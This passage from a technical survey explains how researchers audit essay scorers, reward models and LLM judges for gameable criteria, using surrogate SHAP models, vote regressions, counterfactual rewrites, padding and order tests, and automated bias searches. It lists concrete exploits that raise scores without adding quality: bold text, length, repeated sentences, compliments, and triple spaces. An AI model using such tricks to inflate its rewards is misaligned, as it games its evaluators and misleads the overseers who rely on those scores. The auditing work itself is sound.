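In the fourth step, the auditor measures fidelity, usually by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scorer's scores that the surrogate reproduces. To calculate it, the auditor divides the sum of the squared prediction errors by the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their average, then subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the scorer gives four held-out essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and the surrogate predicts 2.5, 3, 4 and 4.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average add up to 5, so $R^2$ is 0.9. A surrogate that predicted the average for every essay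 would get 0.

An auditor can compute attributions for some scorers directly, without a surrogate. Bamdev, Grover and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens*, built a scorer of spoken English whose inputs are measured properties of fluency, pronunciation, content, grammar and vocabulary, and sound. They could therefore compute Shapley values for the scorer itself, and they concluded that it had learned the criteria in the human raters' rubric. When a scorer reads raw text, the auditor has to choose the properties and check the surrogate's fidelity.

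Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, carried out all five steps on six scorers based on DeBERTa, a transformer. The essays came from three writing prompts for American pupils in grades 6 and 8, with nearly 13,000 responses to each. For every prompt, one scorer marked Expression and another marked Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. The scorers' agreement with human markers was between 0.78 and 0.89. Hemenway and Wolfe measured 61 features of each essay and compared four kinds of surrogate:

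| Surrogate | $R^2$ across the six scorers | Essays used for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on six groups of features chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 | The essays used for fitting |
| Linear model on clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | The essays used for fitting |
| Linear model on statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | The essays used for fitting |
| Random forest on all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out essays |

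A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 100, so it can represent thresholds and interactions. It had the highest fidelity for every scorer, even though the check applied to it was harder. If Hemenway and Wolfe had chosen the six groups for being easy to understand, their ranking would have described a model that left around half or more of the variation in the scores unexplained.

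They then ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values in the random forest. Cohesion strength came first for all six scorers, and response completeness was consistently near the top. Despite their names, both measures depend on the number of sentences. Cohesion strength combines this number with the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences, and response completeness is just the number itself, up to a maximum of five. The ranking therefore can't show whether the scorers reward connected writing or long essays.

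Based on the formulas, one trick to test is writing the same sentence five times, which gives an essay the highest possible overlap between neighbouring sentences and the highest possible completeness. The surrogate might give such an essay a good score, but it is unknown whether DeBERTa would. Few pupils write this way, so the essays used to check fidelity provide little evidence of how either model would score one.

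High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate uses the same properties as the scorer. Suppose a scorer counts only words, the surrogate is given only the number of sentences, and the two counts have a correlation of 0.95. The surrogate then reaches an $R^2$ of 0.90, well within the range that Hemenway and Wolfe found, and its predictions are attributed entirely to sentence count. A pupil who split her sentences in two because of this result would not raise her score, since the scorer counts only words.

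The part of the scores that a surrogate fails to reproduce can also matter. With an $R^2$ of 0.95, the typical error is still 22% of the standard deviation of the scores, and with 0.81 it is 44%. Missing a phrase that adds half a point but occurs in one essay out of a hundred would barely lower the surrogate's fidelity, even if every pupil could learn to use the phrase.

To compare the rankings with the marking rubrics, Hemenway and Wolfe decided in advance which features matched each part of the rubric. Matching features accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions, because cohesion and completeness dominated there too. The Conventions scorers may have learned to reward long, connected essays, which would be a serious fault. But the features include only crude measures of correctness, such as a check for certain subject-verb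 agreement errors. If the scorers responded to mistakes that no feature records, the surrogate would attribute the effect to measured features that tend to accompany correct writing. Hemenway and Wolfe can't tell these explanations apart, and they add that one researcher matched the features to the rubric, with no independent check.

The main caution is that the SHAP values describe the random forest, not DeBERTa. Many of the 61 features are also combinations of others, so the credit for a single property such as length can be split among several features. The ranking uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of each effect.

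### Style in human votes

The kind of regression used as a surrogate to explain a model's scores can also explain people's choices. This matters for reward models because they learn from such choices. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses the site's French-language votes, excluding ties. Its main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 votes on answers from 116 chatbots.

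They used a logistic regression, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the two chatbots, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature. Without the sum, this is the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena, another website that ranks chatbots by votes, had earlier added style terms in a similar way.

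The regression is a very simple reward model. It minimises the usual loss for training reward models, with a response's reward defined as a constant for the chatbot that wrote it plus $\gamma_f$ points for each unit of style. The weights therefore suggest what a reward model could learn from the votes, and they are easy to read.

Each weight depends heavily on which other features are in the regression. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer's lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation:

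| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column comes from the 127,092 votes for which every language measurement was available. On those votes, bold text has a weight of +20.4% when the regression includes only formatting features and +11.0% when it also includes length and language. Answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and contain more lists, and a regression credits a feature with the effects of anything correlated with it that the regression leaves out. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that even the last column doesn't isolate each feature's own contribution.

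The effects on any single vote are small. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an 11% increase in the odds raises one answer's chance from 50% to 52.6%. The regression classifies 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting features alone and 64.2% with the full set of style features. But a policy can add bold text to every response, so a slight preference in the votes can still have a large effect on how it writes.

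Length has an average weight of +8.3%, but the figure is much higher for shorter answers. Among these, a one-standard-deviation lead in length goes with a 44.6% increase in the odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. A short answer often leaves something out, so part of the preference for length may be a preference for complete answers. Variety of vocabulary has a weight of +16.8%, the most stable positive weight after that of bold text. It is measured in windows of 50 words so that long answers don't automatically score lower.

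A reward model might learn a larger weight for bold text than +11.0%. The regression includes which chatbot wrote each answer, so it can attribute wins to the chatbot's general strength. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed this information but kept the other features, the weight of bold text rose to +29.1%. A reward model isn't given the chatbot's name either, so if stronger chatbots use more bold text, it can lower its loss by treating bold text as a sign of a strong chatbot, unless it finds better evidence of quality in the answer.

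None of these weights shows that bold text causes people to vote for an answer. Formatting may sway voters whatever the content, or better chatbots may use bold text to organise their answers better. Bold text would be a spurious criterion only in the first case. Accounting for each chatbot's general strength is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the same chatbot may also format its good answers more carefully than its bad ones. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the formatting and keeps the content the same.

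Code blocks go with more wins for programming questions (+13.1%) and fewer for writing tasks (−6.1%), as one would expect if voters cared whether the formatting was useful. The weight on bold text is +15.8% when users vote after a single message and +3.1% when they vote after more than one. Voters who have seen more of a chatbot's work may rely less on formatting, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

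Subtracting the style terms, with all the features included, moves 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking. On the website's own leaderboard, which uses a simpler adjustment, GPT-5.3 moved from 47th to first in July 2026. The adjusted rankings agreed no better than the raw one with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and doesn't use votes. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after the adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The correlation should have risen if the adjustment removed only bias, so these results don't support that idea, although only 38 chatbots appear in both rankings and the differences could be due to chance.

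### An LLM judge of short stories

Researchers have run similar regressions on the scores of LLM judges. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines a judge that scores short stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. The researchers built the judge from several Llama and Qwen models, choosing the versions that agreed best with human ratings. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.646 on the stories used to choose the versions. The judge then scored 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without this training.

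The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. Seven human readers comparing the same stories preferred it in 55.2% of their votes. The researchers measured the stories' length, sentence length and vocabulary to see which features were associated with high marks. Within pairs, sentences one standard deviation longer were associated with an engagement mark 0.59 standard deviations lower. The mark was 0.54 lower for the same increase in total word count and 0.28 lower for the same increase in vocabulary variety. In the French votes, more varied vocabulary was associated with more wins, so even the direction of an association may not carry over to another kind of text or scorer.

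Short sentences are easy to produce, which makes them a plausible gameable criterion for this judge. But the human readers also tended to prefer the reasoning model when its sentences were shorter than its rival's, with a correlation of 0.59, so the judge may have exaggerated a preference that readers share. Sentence length also can't explain all of the judge's choices. The stories by DeepSeek-R1 had sentences about as long as those by DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, yet the judge preferred R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, while the readers leaned towards V3. Some other property must have led the judge to prefer R1, and a regression can identify that property only if it was measured.

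The result for total length covers only a narrow range, because the stories were all meant to have between 400 and 600 words and the researchers generated some several times to keep them close to 500. The negative association therefore doesn't show what the judge would do with a story padded to 1,000 words. The researchers treat all of these figures as descriptive because the 60 pairs come from only 20 premises.

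### Word-level credit in reward models

Most work on word-level attribution for reward models uses it to train policies, not to audit the reward model. A reward model gives one score for a whole response, so the policy gets no information about which words contributed to it. Attribution divides the score among the parts of the response so that each part can be rewarded separately. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values. The parts are single tokens in short responses, phrases in longer ones and sentences in the longest, which keeps the number of combinations manageable. To score a combination, *SCAR* keeps the chosen parts, fills the other positions with empty spaces and runs the reward model. It sets the value of a response with no parts to zero instead of computing it with the reward model.

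These two choices affect the credit. Suppose a response consists of a compliment and an answer, and the reward model gives these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Compliment and answer | 2.0 |
| Answer only | 1.5 |
| Compliment only | −3.0 |
| Blank | −6.0 |

Adding the compliment to the answer raises the score by 0.5, which is the relevant effect for a policy that has learned to answer. Adding it to a blank response raises the score by 3, so the compliment's Shapley value is 1.75, the average of the two. If the blank response's score is instead set to zero, adding the compliment to it lowers the score by 3, and the Shapley value becomes −1.25. An auditor who relied on the sign would wrongly conclude that the compliment lowers the reward model's score.

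With $N$ parts, each part comes first in $1/N$ of the possible orders. Replacing a blank score of $s$ with zero therefore changes every part's exact Shapley value by $s/N$. The ranking of parts within a response stays the same, but their values can change sign, and the values change more in short responses than in long ones. The zero is also arbitrary, since only differences between rewards are meaningful.

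The filler can also change the order. If the reward model scored the compliment −1 instead of −3 when a different symbol replaced the answer, the compliment's value would rise from −1.25 to −0.25 and the answer's would fall from 3.25 to 2.25, even though the original response was the same.

Koo and colleagues, who use SHAP and LIME for the same purpose, also convert the token scores into positive shares of the reward that add up to one. This would hinder an audit, because a word that lowered the score gets a small positive share and becomes hard to distinguish from a harmless word. In their examples, nearly all of the methods also gave a large share to the marker that ends the response. They suspect this is because the reward model learns to produce its score at that position. The marker may well matter to the calculation, but identifying it doesn't help an audit, since every finished response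 contains it and a policy can't gain an advantage from it.

Success in training is not good evidence that the credits are accurate, because credits can help a policy learn without measuring each word's effect correctly. In one experiment by Koo and colleagues, a policy trained with SHAP credits reached almost the same average reward as one trained with the undivided score, 5.91 compared with 5.94. It beat the starting model in 54.0% of comparisons by an LLM judge, while the other policy won 48.7%. Both teams also offer proofs that dividing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the reward model gives flattery higher scores, the best policy still flatters. The proof by Koo and colleagues covers every additive attribution method, including inaccurate ones.

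## Measuring one attribute by rewriting the response

The kind of experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues recommended for human votes is easy to run on an automated scorer. An auditor takes a response, changes one attribute, and scores both versions. This measures how much the score changes when only that attribute changes, rather than which feature gets the credit for a score. A difference between the two scores would establish the first condition for a gameable criterion, that the score depends on the attribute.

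A counterfactual rewrite is a version of a response edited to change only one attribute. This is hard to do because making a response longer or more flattering usually also changes its wording, tone or content.

### The average treatment effect

Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt $X$, imagine two responses, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, that are identical except that the first has the attribute. Reber and colleagues define the effect of the attribute on a reward model $R$ as the average treatment effect,

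$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

A dataset contains at most one response from each such pair, so the auditor has to construct the other. Simply comparing the average rewards of responses with and without the attribute avoids this work, but the difference has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0)) \mid W=1\big]}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(0)) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]}_{\text{other differences between the groups}}$$

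Suppose that a compliment adds 0.2 points to a response's score, and that a strong chatbot wrote most of the responses with compliments. The responses with compliments would average 3.0 points without them, and the other responses average 2.0. Comparing the two groups' actual averages, 3.2 and 2.0, gives a difference of 1.2 points, six times the real effect. A larger dataset wouldn't help, since the strong chatbot's responses would still be better for other reasons.

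The first part of the sum is the average effect on responses that already have the attribute. The average effect on responses that lack it can be quite different, as Reber and colleagues found for several reward models. A gaming audit is mostly about responses that lack the attribute, because a student or a policy raises the score by adding it.

### One rewrite and two rewrites

Reber and colleagues use GPT-4o to write the missing half of each pair. They tell it to change only the attribute, but it makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

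They demonstrate the consequences on film reviews, using an attribute that should not affect the reward, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel and left the others alone. One of these reviews begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", then rewrote that version to start with "It" again.

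| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

An auditor who compares the original with the rewrite gets −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, and would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The two rewrites also differ in their first letter, but neither has typos, and comparing them gives an effect of zero.

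The method, which Reber and colleagues call RATE, makes this second comparison for every response. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for the result of telling the LLM to rewrite $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$. The difference for a response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute},\\ R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it doesn't}.\end{cases}$$

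The average of $\delta$ over all responses estimates the average treatment effect, and the average over each group estimates the effect for that group. The original response is used only to produce the rewrites, and the calculation does not include its score. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions:

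1. **Errors independent of direction.** The rewriter's unintended changes follow the same pattern whether it is adding the attribute or removing it.
2. **Additive reward.** The reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on things the rewriter never changes, such as the topic. The other depends on things it may change, such as spelling.

Let $\mu$ be the average value of the second part after a rewrite. RATE compares two rewritten versions, so $\mu$ appears in both scores and cancels. With a single rewrite, the original keeps its own spelling and formatting, which contribute $a$ points. The error is then $a-\mu$ for a response that has the attribute and $\mu-a$ for one that lacks it.

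These errors have opposite signs. If the two groups are the same size and equally badly spelled, the errors cancel in the overall average, and one rewrite is enough. They don't cancel when the flaws are correlated with the attribute, as in the altered film reviews. A second example from the same experiment starts with a consonant and has no typos, and its three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. The average effect over the two examples is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two.

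### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues used the film reviews with typos in one of three tests where they knew roughly what the answer should be. As they misspelled more of the words in reviews whose first letter was a vowel, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose score should hardly depend on length. The researchers selected about 9,000 film reviews in proportions that varied the correlation between length and sentiment, from none (half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long) to complete (all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short). The simple comparison's estimate rose with the correlation, giving a large effect of length. Both rewriting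 methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of the reward model ArmoRM, using samples in which helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex. The true effect was unknown but should have stayed the same across samples. RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant than the simple comparison's did. This is weaker evidence, because an estimate can be stable and wrong. For example, if the rewriter's unintended improvements are worth 0.3 points when it adds the attribute and 0.1 when it removes it, RATE overestimates the effect by 0.2 points for every response, whatever the sample.

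### How large is length bias?

When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

The paper includes eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an internet forum, with the rewards that ArmoRM gave to each original and its two rewrites. One of them shows how this can happen. It is a short answer about the history of shooting games, with careless punctuation and no capital letters, and it scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, it still scored 0.147. About four fifths of the gain remained after the shortening, so that part probably came from tidier writing rather than length.

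Across all eight answers, the estimated effect of length is 0.014 with the simple comparison, 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to determine the size of the effect, and in three of them RATE's estimate for length is negative.

A team at NCSOFT built a reward model to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model, FsfairX. According to the same analysis in RATE, the new model reduces length bias by less than it first appears, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

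Length may still be gameable when its average effect is small. The average could combine gains on short responses with losses on long ones, as with the essay scorer whose marks peak at 300 words. It also covers only GPT-4o's way of lengthening a text, and other kinds of padding might raise the score more. Reber and colleagues say they don't know how far a measured effect carries over to a policy trained on the score.

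### When the assumptions fail

When the attribute is length, the rewriter's errors probably depend on the direction of the change. A rewriter has to add material to lengthen an answer, possibly a fact or an example, and has to leave something out to shorten one. These changes don't cancel, and the estimated effect of length includes the value of the added facts.

Another experiment provides some evidence of asymmetry between adding and removing a behaviour. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of what a reward model seems to score highly. An LLM added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Adding worked more often than removing in 21 of 24 comparisons. For one explainer, the success rates were 65% for adding and 59% for removing.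 This pattern would appear if the LLM improves any response it rewrites, or if the reward model raises scores more when a behaviour is added than it lowers them when the behaviour is removed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The second assumption fails when the rewriter's side effects change the reward by different amounts depending on the attribute. Suppose length has no effect of its own, but the rewriter always inserts headings, which add 0.5 points to a long response and nothing to a short one. RATE compares a long response with a short one, both with headings, and estimates that length adds 0.5 points. A student who lengthens an essay that has no headings would gain nothing. The estimate does hold for text that resembles the rewriter's output, which may be the relevant case if the policy has a similar style.

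Some attributes don't apply to some responses. In one example, a chatbot answers a question about folding clothes by asking whether the user wants them all the same size or perfectly square. This reply has no sentiment to reverse. When GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, the result described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they concede that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective.

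### Adding human votes

RATE does not measure whether the attribute improves the response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by showing the rewritten pairs to people. It used double rewriting to produce 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Four reward models, three LLM judges, and three people per pair chose between the two versions.

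The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The figure for lists overstates the problem, because people mostly chose the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The LLM judges preferred the answer that agreed excessively with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

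These percentages show how often one version wins but not by how much. A reward model that added 0.01 points to every list would always choose the list between otherwise equal answers, but such a small bonus might rarely change the choice between answers of different quality. The average treatment effect has the opposite weakness, since a few large differences can dominate it. An auditor can report both from the same scores.

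The votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, because people can be misled by a confident list too. Some of the rewrites may also improve the answer. In one example, the short version says that regular exercise strengthens the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The long version is wordy, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day. A model that scores it higher may be rewarding that advice.

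### Explaining one comparison

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use rewriting to explain why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another, which an average over many responses doesn't do. They listed 15 attributes in advance, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, an LLM first identifies the relevant words in both answers. It then edits the text around those words to make the preferred answer worse, or the rejected answer better, on that attribute. Limiting the edits to these places keeps the new version close to the original.

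Jiang and colleagues call an edited response a counterfactual if the edit reverses the reward model's preference, and a semifactual if it doesn't. In their illustration, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the preferred answer recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend. Making the advice vaguer lowers its reward but leaves it ahead of the rejected answer. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" drops it below the rejected answer, so honesty mattered more than detail in this comparison.

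Attributes can be ranked for the whole reward model by the share of comparisons each one reverses. Jiang and colleagues checked this on three fairly small models, only one of which had been trained on examples of harmful and harmless answers. On questions that invite harmful answers, that model was most sensitive to harmlessness and related attributes, as it should be. The method also exposed a fault in that model, which scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights higher when the edits made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two larger models also favoured disrespectful versions.

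As with Barach's hiring decisions, whether a change reverses the outcome depends on how close the original case was, so the ranking partly reflects which comparisons the auditor chose. When one answer was edited at a time, at least one edit to each answer reversed the preference in 33% of comparisons in a dataset with answers of around 800 words. The figures were 69% and 80% in two datasets with answers of a sentence or two. The method also uses a single rewrite, so any unintended improvement by the LLM counts as part of the attribute's effect.

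He and colleagues used the 15 attributes as a baseline in their own experiment. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and picked three attributes that might explain the preference. Adding the attribute raised the score and removing it lowered the score in only 19% to 23% of cases, compared with 35% to 38% when GPT-4o described the difference in its own words. This result is stronger evidence against broad labels than against the reversal test, because GPT-4o didn't use that test to pick the attributes. A broad label like "clarity" lets the rewriter change almost anything, unlike a specific description such as "breaks the solution into numbered steps".

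### Padding and order tests for LLM judges

Some edits don't need a rewriter. An auditor can append the same harmless sentence to any answer and know exactly what changed. This padding takes no effort and doesn't improve the answer, so if a judge reliably prefers the padded answer, the padding meets all three conditions for a gameable criterion.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran this test on eight LLM judges (four versions of Qwen3 and four of MiniMax-M2). They used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs meant to be hard to judge. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The weakest judge picked the better answer in only 46.3% of the pairs, which is below chance, so it had little basis other than length for choosing. Yang and colleagues caution that the results come from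 one dataset and a small group of models. They also used a single padding text, and a judge that ignores it might respond to another.

The second test swaps the order of the two answers. Nothing in either answer changes, so any change of verdict is an error. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax models in 11.7% to 14.7%. A policy usually can't choose where its answer appears, so a preference for one position is rarely gameable, but it can distort every other test. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 70% of the time, regardless of padding. The padded answer will win 70% of the comparisons if the auditor always puts it first, but 50% if she uses each order equally often.

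The problem can be worse in other tasks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the order of the passages changed which passage the model chose in 24% to 45% of pairs. In about three quarters of these cases, the model assigned a probability above 0.95 to its choice both times, so checking a judge's confidence can't replace testing both orders.

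Whether a judge favours length also depends on what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports two tests of five judges. In the first, the longer answer contained filler. Three judges preferred it, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. In the second, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. An auditor who ran only the second test would have found a strong preference for length in every judge, including the two that don't reward filler.

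*BabelJudge* (2026) uses stricter padding that repeats sentences already in the answer. The longer version is then strictly worse, so nobody can defend a preference for it on the grounds of completeness.

Yu and colleagues tried to change length without changing meaning. An LLM summarised or expanded search passages and checked that each new version kept the original meaning. The summaries consistently received lower relevance labels. Expansion raised the labels of passages that had started low, but sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. A student who learned only that short texts lose marks might therefore pad an already good essay and gain nothing. However, the same LLM wrote the new versions and checked their meaning, and a summary can keep the general sense while losing details that matter to the query.

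Judge audits often combine template edits with LLM rewrites. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven biases. For four of them, it uses a fixed template that leaves the body of the answer unchanged. The other three, verbosity, sentiment and appeals to authority, require an LLM to rewrite the answer, and people checked that the rewrites didn't noticeably change its quality. Templates give cleaner results, but they can only test attributes that can be inserted mechanically.

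### Attributes that can't vary alone

Measuring the effect of length alone would require adding length and nothing else. *CoLD* (2025), which studies length bias in reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, explains that this would take a step with no meaning but exactly the same length as the original. No such step exists, so the researchers use noise as an approximation and accept that their estimate may still include some effect of meaning.

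It is also difficult to decide what should happen to the rest of the text when the attribute changes. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) aims to estimate the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. Estimating this effect requires a description of everything else in the text, and whatever the description leaves out can bias the result. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal rewrite as one that also includes any changes the attribute causes elsewhere in the text. If a new argument makes an essay longer, the extra length is part of the effect under the second definition but not the first. The second paper calls such perfect rewrites intractable and uses an LLM to approximate them.

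In a gaming audit, the auditor can often avoid having to isolate an abstract attribute by testing a specific trick instead, such as repeating the last paragraph or opening with a given compliment. The scored party would make exactly that edit, so its side effects belong in the measurement. The result is less general, since a low score for one compliment doesn't show that the scorer ignores others.

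She also has to think of the trick before she can test for it. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 attributes, Bharadwaj and colleagues five, and Yang and colleagues a single padding text. LLMs can now propose candidates automatically, but a rewriting test can only measure attributes that a person or an LLM has already proposed.

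## Searching for criteria nobody has named

Researchers now also use LLMs to look for attributes worth testing. An LLM reads responses and their scores, guesses what the scorer rewards, and passes each guess to a rewriting test. Most guesses fail, but an LLM can produce hundreds of them.

### Proposing, testing and mutating

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, describe a search that needs only a reward model's scores. They measure each attribute $A$ by two numbers. $R(A)$ is the average change in reward when a response gains the attribute. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. They call the attribute a bias of the reward model if

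$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is used in place of people. If an attribute improves a response, the judge should vote for the response with that attribute most of the time, so the second inequality is an attempt to test the quality condition automatically.

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as how-to guides or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model may reward an attribute on one topic only. It has five steps:

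1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. An LLM compares several answers to the same prompt and lists attributes that could explain the scores. After merging similar suggestions, the search has 64 candidates.
3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to a sample of answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the new versions with the originals.
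4. The search removes up to 40% of the candidates for low values of $R$ and up to 30% for high values of $J$. From the rest it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. An LLM writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 3 with the survivors and their variations.

The search tests 320 attributes over five rounds and keeps ten. In step 2, the researchers steer the LLM away from obvious answers in two ways. They don't tell it that it is looking for faults in a reward model, because it might then recite the famous ones. They also reverse the scores, so the task appears to be describing what bad answers have in common.

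When a search tries hundreds of attributes, some will seem to have an effect by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the last ten candidates again on new prompts, with three rewriters from different companies, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. They then removed duplicates and anything they didn't consider undesirable. The remaining candidates went to a final test on prompts that the search had never used. To pass, a candidate needed an effect with at least two of the three rewriters. If $p_{(2)}$ is the middle one of the three p-values and 17 candidates are in the test, the requirement is

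$$17 \times 2 \times p_{(2)} < 0.01.$$

P-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 give 0.0068, so the candidate passes even though the result for the third rewriter was not significant. Each candidate had to meet this requirement separately for the reward model and the judge.

The search compares an original answer with a single rewrite, so it lacks the protection of double rewriting against the rewriter's side effects. The judge provides some protection instead, because if a rewriter tidies every text it handles, the judge should prefer the tidier version too, and the candidate fails. But this doesn't help when one edit makes an answer better in one way and worse in another. In the printed examples, the original answer is often a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a mental health professional makes such an answer several times longer. The reward may rise because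 of the advice or because the answer is less curt, and the judge's preference against the advice doesn't show which.

### Results for one reward model

The search examined Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached the final test, and ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of the seventeen, with results for the rewriters GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

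| Added attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge win rate | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
| Uncited quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Both |
| Claim to learn continuously | The chatbot's consciousness | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 | Both |
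| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model only |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge only |

Long bullet points had the largest effect of any attribute when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but a small effect when other models did. Two more of the four candidates that failed for the reward model show the same pattern. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter during the search, so the search could select attributes whose effects depended on how that model writes. Even for confirmed attributes, a single pair is weak evidence, because the changes in reward that two rewriters produced from the same response correlated at only about 0.5.

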